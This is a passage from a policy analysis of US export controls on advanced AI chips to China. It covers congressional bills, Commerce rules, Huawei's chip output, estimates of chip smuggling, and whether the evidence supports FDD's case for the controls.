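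By December, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, Faisal reported, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. On November 19, Representative Brian Mast publicly released data on applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Burnham wanted this kind of oversight, but Mast, who sponsored a bill on chip exports, had his own reasons to act.

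### Chinese companies' access to chips abroad

A Chinese company can use American chips without bringing them into China. It can buy them through a foreign subsidiary, or rent computing power from someone else's data center.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required a license for sales to Chinese firms overseas. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, without making clear whether the license requirement still applied. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, Commerce said that it did. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the guidance let data centers keep using the chips they already had.

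Burnham thought this was too lenient. In FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (June 2, 2026), he asked Commerce to begin revoking Chinese firms' access to chips they had obtained unlawfully, and Congress to investigate how many chips were involved. He also criticized the guidance for not requiring chip producers to check whether their orders were going to Chinese subsidiaries.

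*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a much broader rule that BIS announced on November 16. The rule adds restrictions on exports to data centers in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It is also meant to keep companies based in those countries from training advanced AI models on American chips. Exporters and data centers must check who owns or controls their customers, even indirectly. Sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license because Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get one.

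The ownership checks address the gap that Burnham described in June. His request to take back access to chips already abroad goes further than the new rule, which applies to exports, reexports and transfers.

Rented computing power is a separate legal problem because no chip changes hands. FDD Action argued in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, its June 25, 2026 endorsement of the bill, that BIS has no authority to require a license for such rentals. The bill would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to remote access, including cloud services. FDD Action also wants cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. The House has passed the bill. It is not one of the three bills planned for the NDAA, but the agreed package includes language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers.

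### Tracking chips and reviewing sales

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smuggling after chips leave the United States. It would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are and make companies report suspected diversion. FDD Action endorsed the bill on March 25, 2026, in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), arguing that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling without technical help. In a separate alert to lawmakers, FDD Action (2026) noted that the required mechanisms could not affect how the chips function.

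Under the draft, companies might rely on inspections, written attestations or signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. On November 30 it said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors. The version planned for the NDAA would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so companies might not have to track each chip electronically.

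The AI OVERWATCH Act would require Commerce to send proposed export licenses to Congress, which would have 30 days to block them through a joint resolution. Congress has used the same procedure for arms sales since 1976. Commerce would also have to certify that the exports would not leave American customers short of chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) backed the bill on January 21. The review is a weak check on a president who favors a sale, because he can veto the resolution.

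The current version is stricter about the best chips. For at least 18 months, it would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation ahead of the H200, and of comparable products. Other advanced chips would go through the 30-day review, so a future administration could still allow H200 sales to China unless Congress stopped them. That falls short of what Burnham has argued for since 2025.

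In the April 16 briefing, FDD Action also supported several enforcement bills meant to encourage insiders to report violations, raise penalties and allow more time to bring cases. The bills are also meant to give more technical capacity to BIS, which the center's own memo left off its list of understaffed agencies.

### The defense bill

On June 17, 2026, more than 20 former officials, national security experts and heads of advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, asking them to put five measures into the NDAA. FDD Action organized the letter and announced it in *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026). The five measures were the four bills already described and penalties for "distillation attacks", in which a company sends an AI model huge numbers of queries and uses the answers to copy its abilities.

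| Bill | What it would do | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act (H.R. 8170, S. 4281) | Restrict chipmaking equipment and its servicing, and press allies to do the same | Planned for the NDAA, with a softer servicing rule |
| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447, S. 1705) | Require tracking of exported AI chips | Planned for the NDAA |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875, S. 4456) | Ban some AI chip sales and let Congress review others | Planned for the NDAA, with added language on remote access |
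| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683, S. 3519) | Extend export controls to cloud access | Passed by the House; not in the NDAA plan as a separate bill |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Penalize distillation attacks | Not one of the three bills planned for the NDAA |

A month after the letter, the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) carried a report that the Senate's version of the NDAA would include the first three bills. The timing fits FDD Action's campaign but does not show that the letter led to their inclusion. Lawmakers of both parties had already pushed these bills for months, and Heritage Action, American Compass and the Foundation for American Innovation asked for the same three, according to The Daily Signal's *Heritage Action Joins Letter Urging AI Protections Against China*. The clearest sign of a working relationship between FDD Action and Congress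 came earlier, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* quoted FDD Action's endorsement alongside one from American Compass.

In July, China denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Opposition in Washington has mattered more in the past. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's NDAA.

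Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed this year. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported this on December 3, the day Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about chip exports. Congress aims to hold its final vote on the NDAA before the holiday recess.

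## Does the evidence support FDD's case for chip controls?

The evidence supports FDD's main claim, that export controls keep China short of advanced AI chips, but it fits poorly with FDD's account of smuggling. In 2025 FDD described smuggled chips as arriving in small batches, yet by the end of that year smugglers had probably supplied about a third of China's computing power for AI.

The most direct statement of the case is FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief of September 8 that replies to five objections. FDD argues that:

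- China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the controls, which make it harder.
- The controls keep American AI from risky users without stopping its spread elsewhere.
- Their purpose is to slow China's advanced models, so the existence of such models does not mean they failed.
- Smuggling does not make them useless.
- Selling more chips to China would not make it dependent on American technology.

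### China's push for self-sufficiency

Beijing has spent billions of dollars through a national chip fund since 2014, and it made chips a priority in Made in China 2025, its 2015 industrial plan. FDD says American chip controls took shape only after 2019. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, adds that China built its solar, battery and drone industries without facing comparable controls. Feith, a former National Security Council official, was testifying to the Senate Banking Committee in favor of tighter rules.

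The controls began earlier than FDD acknowledges. McGuire (2025), a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, testified in *Protecting the Foundation* that Commerce put the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018 and nearly drove it out of business. According to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, an attempt in the early 2000s to deny China high-performance processors encouraged the Chinese to try harder to build their own.

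Controls can also speed up a plan that predates them. Chinese toolmakers held 14 percent of their home market in 2023, and McGuire notes that their share had more than doubled since 2020. They started from a low base. A new factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometer chips, which first went on sale in 2004.

Huawei is the critics' strongest example. American companies accounted for a third of its expenses in 2019, but it had been preparing for US restrictions since 2012. Balbontin reports that it raised research spending proportionally more than Apple, Microsoft or Alphabet. He also reports that its HarmonyOS operating system, which began as a backup plan, now runs on over a billion devices. Huawei says it replaced more than 13,000 components in 2023. Balbontin conservatively estimates that Intel, Qualcomm and other American suppliers lost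 more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024, a loss that FDD's brief does not estimate.

But Huawei's recovery was uneven. Its share of the world market for telecom equipment rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent in 2024. Its smartphone share fell from 20 percent in 2019 to almost nothing, and had recovered to only 4 percent by the end of 2024. High-end phones need the most advanced chips, so this pattern fits FDD's argument better than the title of Balbontin's report, *Backfire*, suggests.

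### How far behind are Huawei and SMIC?

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated Huawei's total AI chip output for the year at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch measures output in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

| 2026 estimates from Epoch AI | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
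| Combined power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of 4-bit operations per second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
| Transistors per square millimeter in the foundry's process | 113 million (SMIC) | 224 million (TSMC) |

Other estimates are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated that Huawei's chips would provide 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, even assuming Huawei made two million of them, and 2 percent in 2027. Feith cites 1 to 2 percent of American output.

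High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else. About 750,000 of this year's chips use a slower kind of memory. Another 430,000 or so depend on Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled before the end of 2024 or on memory smuggled in during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

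The controls explain much of this gap. Without them, Huawei could have kept ordering chips from TSMC, and SMIC could have bought EUV machines. Instead, Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometer-class process this decade. But Nvidia would probably still lead without the controls, because its software is more mature.

Comparing chips by raw speed also understates Huawei's strength for some uses. A version of the Ascend 950 due late this year may match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, and Huawei links 384 chips into one system to compensate for each chip's weakness. Its data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

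McGuire judged in November 2025 that the equipment controls were "working—but not well enough". China bought 90 of ASML's more advanced DUV machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Those 90 made up 70 percent of ASML's worldwide sales of the machines that year. SMIC and other foundries can use this stockpile to make more 7-nanometer chips, even if they never make better ones.

### Have the controls slowed China's models?

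Feith told the committee that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. Since 2022, about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

DeepSeek's experience illustrates the effects of the shortage. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had done some of the training on Huawei chips. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers several stages, some of which need far less computing power than others.

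Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. FDD had written five months earlier that DeepSeek's main models relied on chips bought before the controls or rented abroad. If Reuters is right, DeepSeek's progress is weak evidence of what Chinese labs can do without American hardware, and the controls failed to keep some of the best American hardware from one of China's best labs.

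The gap between American and Chinese models depends on the measure. At FDD Action's April 2026 briefing, Ryan Fedasiuk said the United States was clearly ahead in the most capable models and pointed to Anthropic's Mythos. But Chinese models' share of worldwide use had risen from about 1 percent in 2025 to about 30 percent in 2026, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Chinese labs give away small and medium-sized models that are good enough for most office work. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

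FDD is right that a policy meant to slow China can succeed without stopping it. But FDD never says in the brief how much delay would count as success. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report for CSIS, accepts that controls can delay China but argues that they cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. FDD also presents the controls as a way to gain time, so the two disagree mainly about how much the controls can achieve.

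The value of a delay depends partly on how AI develops. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. Even a few months could matter a lot if that process soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, but China has more time to catch up if the effects come gradually.

### Has American AI kept spreading?

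FDD argues that the controls have not held back American AI, mostly by pointing to the size of American companies. It cites Nvidia's market value, then about $4 trillion, and American firms' dominance of cloud computing. These facts show that the companies are thriving, but not which models people in other countries use.

FDD Action's speakers gave a better argument. Customers outside China want more chips than Nvidia can supply, so a chip withheld from China can be sold to someone else. That weakens the claim that Nvidia needs Chinese revenue to pay for research, at least while the shortage lasts.

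The rise of Chinese models to 30 percent of use weakens FDD's statement that American AI "remains the default choice globally". The controls may have had little to do with that rise, which the speakers attributed to free models, low prices and state subsidies. All of those could continue if Nvidia sold freely in China.

### Would chip sales make China dependent?

Beijing's conduct since 2025 supports FDD on this point. Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another Nvidia chip with reduced capabilities, apparently to promote domestic chips, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Beijing has also told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, Tom's Hardware reported. Analysts at Bernstein expect Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI processors to fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming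 years.

Chinese companies are more willing than their government to depend on American chips, and many still rent or smuggle them. That lends some support to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's view that tighter controls speed up China's self-reliance. Balbontin notes that when Washington blocked the H20 in 2025, Huawei's Ascend 910C gained in the Chinese market almost immediately. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). FDD claims that lifting the controls would shorten China's path to self-reliance, but Huawei would also lose sales to Nvidia and have less money to invest.

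Rhodium Group has estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030 under two scenarios. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the second, it enforces controls strictly and withdraws licenses for the H200.

| China's own chip production | Access through American clouds | Strict enforcement |
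|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead whether or not Chinese chipmakers do well, but the benefit is much smaller if they do. This is why the equipment controls matter so much to FDD's argument.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

FDD wrote in September 2025 that smuggled chips come in "small, irregular batches", often at large markups and without warranties. It concluded that black markets could not supply the steady volume of matching hardware needed to train a large model.

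There was already good evidence against this. Gregory Allen told the House science committee that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. He cited The Information's interviews with eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. In June 2025, CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion in chips had entered China in about three months.

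Small sellers exist too. Reporters in 2024 found more than 70 distributors in China, many with only dozens of chips. But two cases make up about nine-tenths of the computing power in the list of alleged diversions in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026):

- In March 2026, the Justice Department unsealed charges over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion in Nvidia-equipped servers made by the American company Supermicro. The indictment specifies $510 million in servers that reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that most of the servers a front company ordered for the defendants went there.
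- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 went.

The alleged cases total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI adjusted for false reports, shipments that never arrived and undetected smuggling, then combined the result with an estimate based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. For comparison, Huawei's entire production this year comes to 880,000.

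The range is wide because Epoch AI had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. It assumed that about a quarter is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion. Trade records offer a separate clue. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. None of these figures include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

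At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on December 3, 2026, Tim Scott raised reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he believed that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, and that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman 2026) quotes a Justice Department official who said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

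The hearing did not settle how many chips China received. McGuire (2026) calls that the most important question in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* and says Huang "could not, or would not" answer it, even for Megaspeed. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List only on November 23, 2026. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded Commerce's letters to Nvidia, which could show what warnings Nvidia received.

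### What would count as failure?

FDD's descriptions of smuggling changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, FDD described smuggling in small batches and concluded that export controls were working. After the Supermicro indictment, FDD Action spoke of "large-scale smuggling networks", and a month later the center's *Gameplan* memo called the controls poorly enforced. Both statements are hard to reconcile with FDD's 2025 description and conclusion, though the authors and units differ and new evidence had appeared. FDD Action nevertheless argued in its readout that the smuggling shows the controls are working, because China would not need black markets if it could buy openly.

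FDD had put this more strongly in 2025, writing that leakage "proves that export controls bite, not that they fail". Feith also treats smuggling as a sign of success. A black market shows that buyers can't get all they want legally, but it would show that whether smugglers brought in a thousand chips or a million. If little smuggling means enforcement works, and a lot means the controls restrict supply, no amount of smuggling could count against the policy.

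Prices would be a better test of whether the controls work. If smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones and buyers could get as many as they wanted, the controls would be having little effect. Epoch AI says black-market prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what manufacturers charge. That is a large extra cost for Chinese buyers, though a well-funded lab may be willing to pay it.

FDD's claim that black markets can't support the training of large models is also testable, and the Reuters report about DeepSeek is evidence against it. But one model trained on smuggled chips would not show that Chinese labs can do this regularly. Showing that would require evidence that several labs train large models on smuggled chips and replace those chips with each new generation.

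Neither FDD nor FDD Action has said how much diversion would defeat the policy. At FDD Action's briefing, Craig Singleton said the test should be whether controls slow Beijing down and give Washington more time, but that test sets no threshold. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 smuggling had increased China's AI computing power by roughly half, or more than doubled it at the top of Epoch's range. Rhodium Group estimates that ending smuggling, remote access and H200 sales would give the United States 12 times China's computing power in 2027 instead of 6 times. On these numbers, the leaks and permitted sales together could halve the US lead, which would still be large.

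A national total can also hide a more serious failure, because it doesn't show how the chips are divided among companies. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power of smuggled chips is close to the total that xAI, a leading American lab, had at the end of 2025. If those chips were spread among hundreds of Chinese buyers, they would not give any one company enough computing power to compete with xAI. If most of them went to one or two labs, the controls would have failed at their main task, even with the United States far ahead overall.
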